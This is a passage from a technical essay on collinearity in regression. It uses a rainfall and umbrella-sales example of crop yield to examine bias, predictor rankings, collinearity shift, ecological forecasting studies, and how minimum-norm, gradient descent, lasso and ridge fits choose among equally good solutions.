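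The proof starts from the fact that least squares chooses $\Delta$ to make $x \cdot \Delta$ match $b(x)$ as closely as possible, after subtracting means. A best fit never has more variance than the quantity it fits, and the variance of $b(x)$ is at most $\delta^2$. The variance of $x \cdot \Delta$ is $\Delta'\Sigma\Delta$, which is at least $\gamma^2$ times the squared length of $\Delta$. Therefore

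$$\gamma^2 \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\le\; \Delta'\Sigma\Delta \;\le\; \operatorname{Var}(b(x)) \;\le\; \delta^2 ,$$

and taking square roots gives the bound. For rainfall and umbrellas $\gamma = \sqrt{1-\rho}$. A model error of at most 0.1 can shift the slopes by 0.1 at ρ = 0, by 1 at ρ = 0.99 and by 3.2 at ρ = 0.999.

A small soil difference is enough to reach the limit. Suppose sales exceed rainfall by 0.141 in half the records and fall short by 0.141 in the other half, which makes ρ equal to 0.99. The first half happen to come from districts with slightly better soil, which adds 0.1 to the yield, and the second half from districts with poorer soil, which subtracts 0.1. The table has no column for soil. But the soil effect equals $0.71\,(s - c)$ in every record, so least squares with unlimited data gives

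$$\hat y = 2c + 0.71\,(s - c) = 1.29\,c + 0.71\,s .$$

The soil effect is only a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. If the gap between umbrella sales and rainfall shrinks to 0.045, which makes ρ 0.999, the same soil effect produces weights of −0.24 on rainfall and 2.24 on umbrella sales.

In the first section's example, where yield and sales both levelled off in wet seasons, the weights shift almost as far as the proposition allows. The omitted curve in that example is unbounded, but the proof uses only its variance, so we can replace δ with the curve's standard deviation, 0.42. The bound is then 4.25, and the weights shift from $(2, 0)$ to $(-1, 3)$, a distance of 4.24.

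Shen and colleagues put the two sources of error side by side. For ordinary least squares, the total error in the slopes is of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\gamma} + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma\sqrt n} .$$

Collinearity magnifies both the worst-case shift from model error and the typical error from noise by $1/\gamma$, but only the noise term shrinks as $n$ grows. The two terms are equal when $n = \sigma^2/\delta^2$, whatever the correlation. For a model error of 0.1 and noise of 1, that is 100 records. With more records, the worst-case shift is the larger term, while the standard errors that regression software prints keep falling. In one of the paper's simulations, with ρ = 0.9, going from 500 to 10,000 records lowered the summed error of the least-squares weights only from 3.24 to 3.17.

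Winship and Western (2016) make a similar point for social scientists, who usually treat collinearity as a problem of large standard errors that a bigger sample can solve. They examine the assumption that the predictors are uncorrelated with the error term, which holds everything the model leaves out. If sales have a covariance of η with that term and rainfall has none, the weights shift by

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\rho^2}\,(-\rho,\; 1) .$$

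At ρ = 0.99, a covariance of 0.01 moves about half a unit of weight from rainfall to umbrellas. This shift grows faster with ρ than Shen and colleagues' bound because the calculation holds the covariance fixed. As ρ approaches 1, the remainder of sales varies less, so an omitted factor has to be larger to keep the same covariance with it. Winship and Western propose that analysts state a prior distribution for the covariance, which widens the confidence intervals to reflect doubt about the model as well as sampling error. The width then depends partly on a judgement that analysts cannot check against the table.

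Kalnins reconciles this with the textbook view that collinearity inflates standard errors without biasing the weights. That view is right if the data satisfy the standard assumptions of least squares. If they do not, for example because a common factor influences the variables, collinearity amplifies the resulting bias.

### A slightly inaccurate rain gauge

Measurement error is a common way to violate those assumptions. Suppose the table records rainfall with a random gauge error of variance $\tau^2$, while yield depends on the actual rain. With unlimited data, the weight on umbrellas is

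$$w_s = \frac{2\rho\,\tau^2}{1 - \rho^2 + \tau^2} .$$

Suppose the variance of the gauge error is 2% of the variance of rainfall. If ρ is 0.5, the weight on umbrella sales is only 0.03. If ρ is 0.99, the weights on measured rainfall and umbrella sales are both about 1, because sales are then a second, equally accurate measurement of the rain, and averaging the two predicts the harvest better than using either alone. These weights are optimal for the training distribution, even though umbrella sales have no effect on crops.

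Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate a similar case. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. Over 120 simulated days, their correlation was 0.49, but it fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. The researchers then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt. Only 40% of the variance in these ratings reflected the actual temperature, and a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions with the ratings, ice cream sales appeared to make a statistically significant contribution of their own.

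More data make such false findings more common, because the estimate of a weight that should be zero stays biased while its standard error shrinks. In one of their settings, with 30,000 people, weak correlations of 0.2 and measures of 80% reliability (conventionally considered good in psychology), the false-positive rate was 25% instead of the nominal 5%.

### Best-fitting slopes depend on where the predictors lie

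*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that when the true relation is curved, the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the predictors. If we regress the levelling-off harvest, $y = 2c - 0.3\,(c^2 - 1)$, on rainfall alone in a region where rainfall is normally distributed around $m$, the best slope is $2 - 0.6m$. The slope is 2.6 in a dry region with $m = -1$ and 1.4 in a wet one with $m = 1$, although crops respond to water in the same way in both.

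*Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that two studies with the same variables and the same model may therefore estimate different slopes even if neither contains a mistake. It adds that a model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range, where a straight line approximates a curve well. A good fit to seasons of similar rainfall is therefore weak evidence that the linear form is right. *Assumption Lean Regression* notes that having several predictors magnifies these effects.

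### Ranking the predictors by importance

Many users of a fitted model want to know which predictor matters most. Caraker and colleagues prove that under collinearity no ranking of predictors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts predictor $j$ above predictor $k$ whenever the model relies more on $j$ than on $k$. It is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration, and complete if it orders every pair without ties.

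The proof assumes that for two collinear predictors, $j$ and $k$, there are two models, one relying more on $j$ and the other more on $k$. A complete ranking must put one predictor above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking also puts $j$ above $k$ for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model, which relies more on $k$.

The proof is almost immediate, and the result depends mainly on the assumption that acceptable models rank the predictors differently. Caraker and colleagues derive this disagreement from the small eigenvalue $1-\rho$ when both predictors have the same true weight, because the direction of a tiny step along the valley then decides which predictor ranks higher. With true weights of 2 and 0, the order changes only after more than half the weight has moved, which adds more than $2(1-\rho)$ to the error. Whether the theorem applies to rainfall and umbrellas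 therefore depends on how much extra error the analyst tolerates. Least squares always returns the same weights for the same table, but different tables can give different rankings. With 100 records and ρ = 0.99, about 8% of tables would put umbrellas above rainfall.

Caraker and colleagues state in their abstract that ranking a collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip", but their experiments support this only for predictors of similar importance. They trained 50 gradient-boosting models, each a sum of many small decision trees, on measurements of breast tumours. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. Part of the instability came from changing the test records along with the random seed. With a fixed test set, the share of pairs that swapped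 in more than a tenth of comparisons fell from 37% to 23%.

It is also unclear how far apart two effects must be for their ranking to be stable. In one of the paper's simulations, with ρ = 0.9 and true weights that differed by 0.2, the ranking swapped in 48% of comparisons. In a second simulation with the same correlation and difference, it never swapped.

One proposed remedy is to average the importance scores over many retrained models and report predictors with nearly equal scores as tied. This gives a more stable description of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it adds no evidence about causes, because every model is trained on the same records.

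### How many interventions would settle it

Intervening on a predictor can provide such evidence, and Caraker and colleagues calculate how many records this requires. They compare two hypotheses that swap the predictors' weights, $(\beta+\delta,\ \beta-\delta)$ and $(\beta-\delta,\ \beta+\delta)$. Here δ is half the difference between the weights, not the model error of the previous sections. With β = δ = 1, the hypotheses are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so either rainfall has all the weight or umbrellas do.

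Suppose the agronomist can set rainfall by seeding clouds, but shoppers still respond to the rain, so the correlation remains ρ. Raising rainfall by one unit raises sales by ρ on average. The yield then rises by $(\beta+\delta) + \rho(\beta-\delta)$ under the first hypothesis and by $(\beta-\delta) + \rho(\beta+\delta)$ under the second. These slopes differ by $2\delta(1-\rho)$. The number of records needed to tell them apart is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of this difference, which gives

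$$n \ge \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\eta)^2\,\sigma^2}{4\,\delta^2\,(1-\rho)^2} ,$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\eta$ are constants set by the acceptable rates of the two kinds of error. If both rates are 5%, the numerator is about 10.8 and the formula requires some 27,000 records at ρ = 0.99.

That is far more than least squares needs. The variance of the estimated difference between the weights is $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$, so the number of records should grow only as $1/(1-\rho)$. The extra factor arises because the test uses only the slope of yield on rainfall and ignores the sales column. For a record with rainfall $c$ and sales $s = \rho c + r$, the two hypotheses predict yields that differ by

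$$2\delta\,(c - s) = 2\delta(1-\rho)\,c - 2\delta\, r .$$

The average square of the first term is $4\delta^2(1-\rho)^2$, which is all the slope test uses. The average square of the second is $4\delta^2(1-\rho^2)$, which is much larger when ρ is close to 1. Together they come to $8\delta^2(1-\rho)$. An analyst who records both predictors therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\eta)^2\,\sigma^2}{8\,\delta^2\,(1-\rho)}$$

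records, or 135 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.999, the two requirements are 2.7 million and about 1,350. The proposition is correct for the slope test but is not a lower limit for every analysis of the same experiment. Caraker and colleagues conclude from the faster growth that identifying causes under such interventions is harder than the instability of rankings would suggest. That conclusion doesn't hold once the analyst uses both columns.

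Seeding clouds again gives no better data than ordinary weather, because sales follow artificial rain just as closely. Giving away umbrellas at random would work much better, since it would make sales independent of rainfall. With ρ at 0 and both columns recorded, a few records would be enough to distinguish $(2,0)$ from $(0,2)$, however strong the correlation was in the original table.

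## What happens to predictions when the relation between predictors changes

As long as umbrella sales follow rainfall, the models $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ predict the same harvests, so an agronomist who only wants forecasts does not need to know which column should get the weight. The choice matters once sales stop following rainfall, for example when a shop chain gives umbrellas away or when someone applies the model in a country where people carry umbrellas against the sun.

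In what follows, a unit of rainfall still adds two units of yield, and umbrella sales still have no effect on yield. Only the joint distribution of rainfall and umbrella sales changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and the change in the relation among the predictors is collinearity shift. Shifts that also change how yield relates to rainfall and umbrella sales, as can happen with a hidden common cause, are a separate and harder problem.

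### The excess error

Write β for the true weights, which are $(2,0)$ in the example, and $x$ for the list of predictors. The outcome is $y = \beta \cdot x + \varepsilon$, with the same kind of noise ε as before. A model with weights $w$ then misses by

$$y - w \cdot x = \varepsilon - (w - \beta) \cdot x .$$

We square this and average over the test data. The cross term averages to zero because the noise is independent of the predictors, which leaves

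$$\operatorname{avg}_{\text{test}}\big[(y - w \cdot x)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (w-\beta)'\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,(w-\beta) .$$

The true relation also has an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, so the last term is the model's excess error. The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ contains the averages of $c^2$, $cs$ and $s^2$ over the test data, with both predictors still measured from their training means. It equals the test covariance matrix if the training and test means are the same.

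The formula is the same as the one for the trough in the training error, except that the test distribution replaces the training distribution. A good fit makes the expression small for $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$, but the expression can still be large for $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ if the test data vary in a direction in which the training data hardly varied.

When $s = c$ throughout the training data, every least-squares solution has the form $(2-t,\ t)$, where $t$ is the weight wrongly given to umbrella sales. Then $(w-\beta) \cdot x = t\,(s-c)$, and the excess error reduces to

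$$t^2 \operatorname{avg}_{\text{test}}\big[(s-c)^2\big] .$$

The first factor depends on which solution the fitting program returned, and the second on how far sales and rainfall in the new setting depart from the relation they had in the training records. The training records contain no information about either factor.

The table gives the excess errors for four solutions when both predictors have mean 0 and variance 1 in the test data. It also gives each solution's prediction for a wet season with low sales, $c = 1$ and $s = -1$, in which the true yield is 2.

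| Weights $(w_c, w_s)$ | Prediction at $(1,-1)$ | Excess error if $s = c$ | If $c$ and $s$ are independent | If $s = -c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $(0,2)$ | −2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| $(5,-3)$ | 8 | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Always predict the mean | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row is a baseline that uses neither predictor and predicts an average harvest every year. Its excess error is 4. When the predictors are independent, the umbrella model has twice this error and the even split $(1,1)$ has half. When $s = -c$, the even split's two terms cancel, so it also predicts an average harvest every year.

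For a test correlation between these cases, the excess error is $2t^2(1-\rho_{\text{test}})$. The umbrella model becomes worse than the constant prediction when the correlation falls below 0.5, and the model $(5,-3)$ does so below 0.78. The latter's negative weight on sales gives the same excess error as a positive weight of the same size would, because the formula squares $t$.

A change in the relation between predictors can make predictions worse without changing their correlation. Suppose a promotion adds one unit to sales every season, so that $s = c + 1$. The correlation is still 1, but $(s-c)^2$ is 1 in every season, and the umbrella model has an excess error of 4. If customers instead start to react twice as strongly to the weather, so that $s = 2c$, the correlation is again 1 and the umbrella model again has excess error. The models agree only if the relation between $s$ and $c$ keeps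 the same slope and intercept as in the training data.

### When collinearity does no harm to forecasts

In the section *Correlation, causation and forecasting* of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos say that collinearity, unless it is perfect, is not a concern if readers don't need the separate contributions of the predictors and if the predictors' future values stay within their historical ranges. Belsley (1984), in *Collinearity and forecasting*, quotes an "old saw" with a different condition, that collinearity will not harm forecasts as long as it continues into the forecast period.

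Belsley's version is correct. With exact dependence, every solution has zero excess error whenever $s = c$ in the test data, even for rainfall far outside the historical range, provided that yield is still linear there. The models can therefore agree without the test data staying within that range. Staying within it isn't enough to make them agree either, because their predictions differ by as much as 10 for the season $(1,-1)$, which lies within the ranges of the original three-season table.

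Perfect correlation is not needed for this failure. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, works out the case in which the model has the right form and its weights contain only sampling noise. For two standardised predictors, we take the variances of the estimated weights along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ from the previous section and multiply each by the variance of the test data in the same direction. Adding the two products gives the expected excess error,

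$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[\frac{1+\rho_{\text{test}}}{1+\rho} + \frac{1-\rho_{\text{test}}}{1-\rho}\right].$$

If the correlation stays the same, both fractions are 1 and the total is $2\sigma^2/n$, as before. Once it changes, the second fraction can become very large. These are the values for 1,000 records and noise of variance 1:

| Training correlation | Same correlation in use | Independent in use | Opposite correlation in use |
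|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Hendry's general formula sums the ratio of the new eigenvalue to the old one over all directions, assuming the directions do not change. In his example, the smallest eigenvalue rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and with 100 observations this alone doubles the variance of the forecast error.

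If the agronomist collects 10,000 records instead of 1,000, the values in the bottom row of the table shrink to a tenth. This remedy works only if the model has the right form. In the earlier example where yield and sales both levelled off in wet seasons, more records would still give the weights $(-1, 3)$. If sales become unrelated to rainfall, with variance 1, the average squared error of that fit is about 18, compared with 0.18 for the model $2c$.

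Experiments that find collinearity harmless usually keep it constant between the training and test data. Lieberman and Morris report in *The Precise Effect of Multicollinearity on Classification Prediction* that even extreme collinearity did not affect the cross-validated accuracy of least squares. Cross-validation tests each model on held-out parts of the same dataset, so the relation among the predictors persists. The result agrees with the second column of the table and has no bearing on the other columns.

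### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

A common precaution is to check that each predictor lies within its training range before trusting a prediction. This check flags a record drought but misses a wet season with poor umbrella sales, because rainfall and umbrella sales are each within their training range.

The Mahalanobis distance can catch the combination. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of the training data relative to their spread in that direction, and its square is $x'\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,x$. At ρ = 0.99, the ordinary wet season $(1,1)$ is at distance 1, the extremely wet season $(3,3)$ is at distance 3, and the season $(1,-1)$ is at distance 14.

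If a linear model has the right form, sampling noise in the weights gives the prediction at $x$ a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ times the squared distance. With 100 records and noise of variance 1, the standard error of the predicted yield is 0.1 at $(1,1)$ and 1.4 at $(1,-1)$. Both points are well inside the range of each predictor, so the textbook condition can fail even when the correlation is imperfect.

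In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) used this distance to build a tool for ecologists who project models of where a species can live onto new regions. The tool distinguishes places where at least one variable is outside its training range from places where every variable is in range but the combination is new. They tested it on *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to other countries. Checking each climate variable's range separately would have flagged none of 10,785 points around the world, because every variable was within its range in the reference data, but 6,617 of those points (61%) had distorted correlations.

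A large distance is only a reason for caution, because it depends on the predictors alone. It is the same for the models $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, even though the first predicts the season $(1,-1)$ perfectly.

Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2013) found in *Collinearity* that the correlation between daily temperature and precipitation in four American cities could drift by 0.2 over decades and even change sign. The correlation between temperature and vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how dry the air is, was about 0.8 and fluctuated by only 0.1. They suggest that strong correlations are less likely to vary as much because they reflect a stable causal link.

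A small drop in a strong correlation can raise the excess error by a larger factor than a bigger drop in a weak one, because the error is proportional to $1-\rho_{\text{test}}$. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the error by half, whereas a fall from 0 to −0.2 raises it by only a fifth. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies it by ten.

Dormann and colleagues also describe how such a change could affect a climate forecast. Suppose plant growth depends only on precipitation, but temperature and precipitation are correlated in the records, and the fitted model includes temperature. If the climate scenario has warming with no change in rainfall, the model predicts a change in growth that will not happen. Temperature has the same role here as umbrella sales, and the error can occur even if temperature stays within the range that ecologists have already observed.

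### Evidence from simulated data

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true relation and so knows that only the predictors have changed. Dormann and colleagues used simulations to compare 23 methods. Each dataset had 1,000 records and 21 predictors, with four groups of five correlated predictors and one predictor on its own. They generated the outcome from five increasingly complex relationships, ranging from a single linear predictor to two curved effects with an interaction, in which the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. Eight levels of collinearity and 100 repetitions of each combination gave 4,000 datasets.

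Each training set had five test sets. The first had the same collinearity as the training set, the second had somewhat more, and the third had somewhat less. In the fourth, the relation between the predictors weakened only where they had high values. In the fifth, the predictors were independent.

As collinearity in the training data rose, accuracy did not decline on the first three kinds of test set, but on the other two it declined substantially and became much more variable. Some methods that had predicted well while the collinearity persisted predicted poorly when it changed. Dormann and colleagues infer that these methods had never identified the right predictors or weights.

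Every method predicted less well when the relation between predictors changed. Ridge regression was among the more robust methods, and so was simply keeping one predictor from any pair with a correlation above 0.7. Dormann and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured the second approach, because in four of the five relationships no more than one predictor in each group had any effect. Models built from decision trees and techniques that merge correlated predictors into composite variables did no better overall than ordinary regression.

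In the study by Dormann and colleagues, a reference model that already contained the correct formula gave near-perfect predictions on every test set. They conclude that collinearity does no harm when the form of the relation is known, but the correct formula also specifies which predictors to leave out. For the harvest, it would include rainfall and leave out umbrella sales, so there would be no weight on sales to get wrong. An agronomist who knows only that the relation is linear, and who includes both predictors, could still get that weight wrong.

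The reference model faced some collinearity in the second relationship, where pairs of correlated predictors both had real effects, but the large samples limited the resulting error. With 1,000 records and noise of standard deviation 0.5, one such pair with a correlation of 0.99 would raise the typical error on independent test data from 0.50 to about 0.52. With only a few dozen records, the error would rise much more.

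Dormann and colleagues advise treating predictions under a new collinearity structure as unreliable unless a strong understanding of the mechanism supports them. They leave open how much change is tolerable. Chen, Liang and Feng, in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, tried to put a number on it, also by simulation; Chen and colleagues published a revised version of this preprint in 2023. The simplest of their three relationships was

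$$y = 25 + 2x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 3x_3 + \varepsilon ,$$

with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The second added a squared term and the third also a product of two predictors. They trained on 1,000 records at three levels of collinearity, and in the test data moved the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ through 19 values from −0.9 to 0.9.

They independently moved one predictor beyond its training values by zero to six times its original range, a change they call predictor novelty. Varying the two separately matters because both usually occur together in a new climate. They fitted each training set with linear regression and with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

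Chen and colleagues report that prediction errors doubled when the correlation changed by more than about 0.9, or when a predictor shifted by about 0.4 of its range. Large shifts beyond the training range increased error more than any change in correlation did, and eventually masked the effect of that change. Random forests performed worse than regression because their predictions stop changing once the predictors leave the training range. Chen and colleagues prefer regression only where the analyst knows the true predictors and the type of each relationship, information that was built into their own regressions.

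The reported doubling is small relative to the noise. In the simplest relationship, at the highest training collinearity, the three pairwise correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The general form of Hendry's calculation gives an expected excess error of 0.00075 if nothing changes and 0.0029 if $x_2$ becomes independent of the other two. The square roots are 0.027 and 0.054, almost exactly a doubling for a change of 0.9 in the correlation. These errors are measured from the noise-free outcome. Measured against outcomes that include the noise, the typical error would rise from 0.501 to 0.503, which is too small an increase to notice. The published threshold for regression therefore appears to refer to the noise-free error.

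Changes smaller than this threshold can still matter in other models. All three predictors in this simulation had real effects, the regression had the right terms, and 1,000 records were enough to estimate its weights closely. A model with a large weight on a spurious predictor can fail after a much smaller change. The umbrella model $(0,2)$ predicts worse than a constant after the correlation falls by 0.5 from 1, and at that point its excess error is 4 rather than 0.003.

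### Evidence from real species

With real data the true relation is unknown, so the effect of a change in the relation between predictors is harder to isolate. Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, studied Maxent, a widely used program that estimates where a species is likely to live by comparing the climate where it has been sighted with the climate of the surrounding region. They used sightings of 22 carnivore species in North America and nine marsupial species in Australia, and maps of 19 climate variables.

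For each species, they divided the sightings into four sets, trained on three and tested on the fourth. In one version, a checkerboard pattern mixed the sets across the map, so the test sites resembled the training sites. In the other, each set occupied its own block, so the model had to predict for a new area. They chose up to four climate variables at random, either without restriction or with no two correlated above 0.7. Repeating everything ten times gave 4,928 usable runs. They measured collinearity shift as the average absolute difference between the variables' correlations in the training and test regions.

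Moving to a new block lowered accuracy on every measure. The true skill statistic, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones, fell by 0.07 from about 0.19. Excluding highly correlated variables made no detectable difference in either new or familiar areas. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that Maxent's built-in penalty on complex models reduces the influence of redundant variables, and that choosing a less correlated set does not control how correlations will change elsewhere. The remaining variables were also chosen at random, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone keeps the causal variable and drops its proxy.

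They then regressed accuracy on collinearity shift, environmental novelty, and the amount of collinearity in the training region. The skill statistic was 0.02 lower for each standard deviation increase in collinearity shift and 0.03 lower for each standard deviation increase in environmental novelty. The amount of collinearity in the training region had no association with accuracy. This is the pattern one would expect from the excess-error formula, in which a relation between predictors does not harm predictions if it persists.

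The regression has the same weakness as the umbrella example. Collinearity shift was 1.69 standard deviations higher in the runs that moved to a new block. Since about half the runs did so, the two had a correlation of roughly 0.85, and the regression had no term for the move. A new block may also differ in competitors, land use or the intensity of recording, so the coefficient for collinearity shift could include some of the accuracy lost to those differences. The study shows that accuracy falls where the correlations differ, but it is weaker evidence that the differing correlations cause the fall.

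In *Days of Future Passed*, Estrada-Peña (2026) collected 65,868 dated records of four tick species from 1961 to 2025. He trained Maxent and boosted regression tree models on the records and nine climate predictors from one decade, then tested them on records from later decades. Models that fitted their own decade well often did badly on later ones. About half of the Maxent models scored below 0.5 on an index that runs from −1 to 1, and boosted trees did better.

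Estrada-Peña suggests that changing correlations among the climate variables contributed to Maxent's poorer results. That is plausible, but he did not measure the changes, and his main explanation is that the early records covered only part of the climates in which the ticks can live. Depending on the species, 37% to 67% of the records date from 2020 to 2025, so the places where people looked for ticks changed along with the weather.

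Models trained on several decades of data fitted their training data less well than those trained on one or a few, but predicted later periods far better. A longer record probably contains more combinations of temperature and humidity, including some that don't fit the correlations found in any single decade. It also contains more sightings from more places, and the effects of these two differences can't be separated in this study.

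## How the fitting method chooses among equally good solutions

When umbrella sales match rainfall exactly, every solution has the form $(2-t,\ t)$, and the records contain no information about $t$. The fitting program still returns one solution, which depends on its starting point, the units of the columns or a penalty on large weights.

### The minimum-norm solution

A common rule is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. For the umbrellas, this sum is $(2-t)^2 + t^2$. It is 4 for $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, 34 for $(5,-3)$, and smallest, at 2, for $(1,1)$. The rule divides the slope evenly between identical columns because, after squaring, one large weight adds more to the sum than two moderate weights with the same total.

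Software often computes this solution with the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when Σ is singular. Here Σ stretches the vector $(1,1)$ by a factor of 2 and sends $(1,-1)$ to zero. The pseudoinverse undoes the stretching and adds nothing along $(1,-1)$. The covariances with the outcome are $b = (2,2)$, which lies along $(1,1)$, so halving them gives the weights $(1,1)$. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) writes the full set of solutions as

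$$X^{+}y + (I - X^{+}X)\,u ,$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the table of predictors and $u$ is any vector. The second term, a move within the null space, is perpendicular to the first and can only make the list of weights longer, so $u = 0$ gives the minimum norm.

Gradient descent reaches the same solution when both weights start at zero, even though the error it minimizes does not favor that solution over the others. The method repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. With $s = c$ and rainfall of variance 1, the error is $(w_c + w_s - 2)^2$, and its derivative is $2(w_c + w_s - 2)$ for both weights. Every step therefore adds the same amount to each weight, and the difference $w_c - w_s$ never changes. Starting at $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, the weights go through $(0.4, 0.4)$, $(0.64, 0.64)$ and $(0.78, 0.78)$ as they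 approach $(1,1)$. Starting at $(0,1)$, they end at $(0.5, 1.5)$. To end at $(2,0)$, the rainfall weight would have to start exactly 2 above the umbrella weight, and there would be no reason to choose that start without already knowing the answer.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that when gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it is always the one closest to the starting point. This holds for any step size, and also when each step uses only a random subset of the records. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) proves the corresponding result for any quadratic error with a minimum, which covers noisy yields that no weights can fit perfectly.

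Other algorithms can reach different final weights. Gunasekar and colleagues analyse a family of methods, including some that multiply the weights instead of adding to them. When $s = c$, such a method multiplies both weights by the same factor, which preserves their ratio. From a start of $(0.1, 0.3)$ it ends at $(0.5, 1.5)$, whereas ordinary gradient descent ends at $(0.9, 1.1)$. For some methods in their paper, the final weights also depend on the step size. A program that minimises the error over one weight at a time, starting from zero, gives the whole slope to the first column it handles, so the order of the columns determines whether umbrellas appear to help the crops.

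### Units, and the lasso

Suppose the shops report sales in a different unit, so that $s = 3c$. A perfect fit now requires $w_c + 3w_s = 2$, and the minimum-norm weights are $(0.2, 0.6)$. Sales supply $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ of the slope of 2, and rainfall supplies only 0.2, because a column of larger numbers needs a smaller weight to contribute the same amount. If the unit makes $s = c/3$ instead, the weights are $(1.8, 0.6)$ and the shares are reversed. In general, with $s = kc$, sales supply the fraction $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the slope.

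The two versions fit the old records equally well. If sales later become independent of rainfall, with their variance unchanged, the excess error is 6.48 for the first version and 0.08 for the second.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of their squares, and its choice changes more abruptly when a column is rescaled. With $s = c$, the sum is 2 for every split between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the lasso has no preference among them. It rules out only solutions with a negative weight, such as $(5,-3)$, for which the sum is 8. With $s = 3c$, the sum is 2 using rainfall alone and 0.67 using umbrella sales alone, with weights $(0, 2/3)$, so the lasso puts the entire slope on umbrella sales. Analysts often use the lasso to select predictors, discarding those with a weight of zero. Here they would discard rainfall, the only column that affects the harvest.

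Most analysts first standardise the predictors, dividing each by its standard deviation. This restores $s = c$ and makes the result independent of the original units, but it is only one of several possible scalings. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted the lasso to four real datasets, both with standardised predictors and with each predictor divided by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, of chemical measurements, the five predictors with the largest weights under standardisation all had a weight of zero under the other scaling.

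### The case for the even split

A serious argument for $(1,1)$ comes from optimal recovery, a branch of mathematics. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) describes the approach, which judges an estimate by its distance from the farthest candidate that agrees with both the data and some prior knowledge. The best estimate is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all such candidates.

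If we know only that the true weights in the umbrella example are $(1+u,\ 1-u)$ for some $u$ between −1 and 1, they could lie anywhere from $(0,2)$ to $(2,0)$. The distance from an estimate $(1+a,\ 1-a)$ to the true weights is $\sqrt2\,|u-a|$, which in the worst case is $\sqrt2\,(1+|a|)$. This worst-case distance is smallest at $a = 0$, the minimum-norm solution. If rainfall and sales become independent, the worst-case excess error is 2 for $(1,1)$ and 8 for $(0,2)$ or $(2,0)$.

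The general result holds when prior knowledge confines the truth to an ellipsoid centred on zero. According to *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023), one linear rule is then optimal both for each dataset and over all datasets together. *Nonlinear Optimal Recovery in Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes the minimum-norm solution as optimal even without a bound on the truth, when the error is divided by the size of the truth. In the example, that ratio never exceeds 1 for the even split, but it reaches 1.41 for a rule that always attributes the effect entirely to rainfall if umbrellas are the cause.

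The argument is valid, but it depends on the symmetry. An agronomist who knows that umbrellas do nothing for crops has only one candidate left, $(2,0)$, so that is the centre. The symmetry also depends on the units. If we are equally unsure about the weights when $s = 3c$, the centre is $(0.2, 0.6)$, which gives umbrellas 90% of the slope. Someone with better knowledge can build it into the rule by penalizing some weights more than others. When $s = c$, penalizing the squared umbrella weight nine times as heavily changes the solution from $(1,1)$ to $(1.8, 0.2)$.

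### Ridge regression when the predictors differ slightly

When sales no longer copy rainfall exactly, least squares with unlimited data returns $(2,0)$, and a penalty can move the weights away from it. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the explicit solution, which in terms of covariances is $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} b$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With unlimited data and true weights β, $b = \Sigma\beta$, so

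$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\beta .$$

Take $\beta = (2,0)$, a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Then $\Sigma\beta = (2,\ 1.9)$ and

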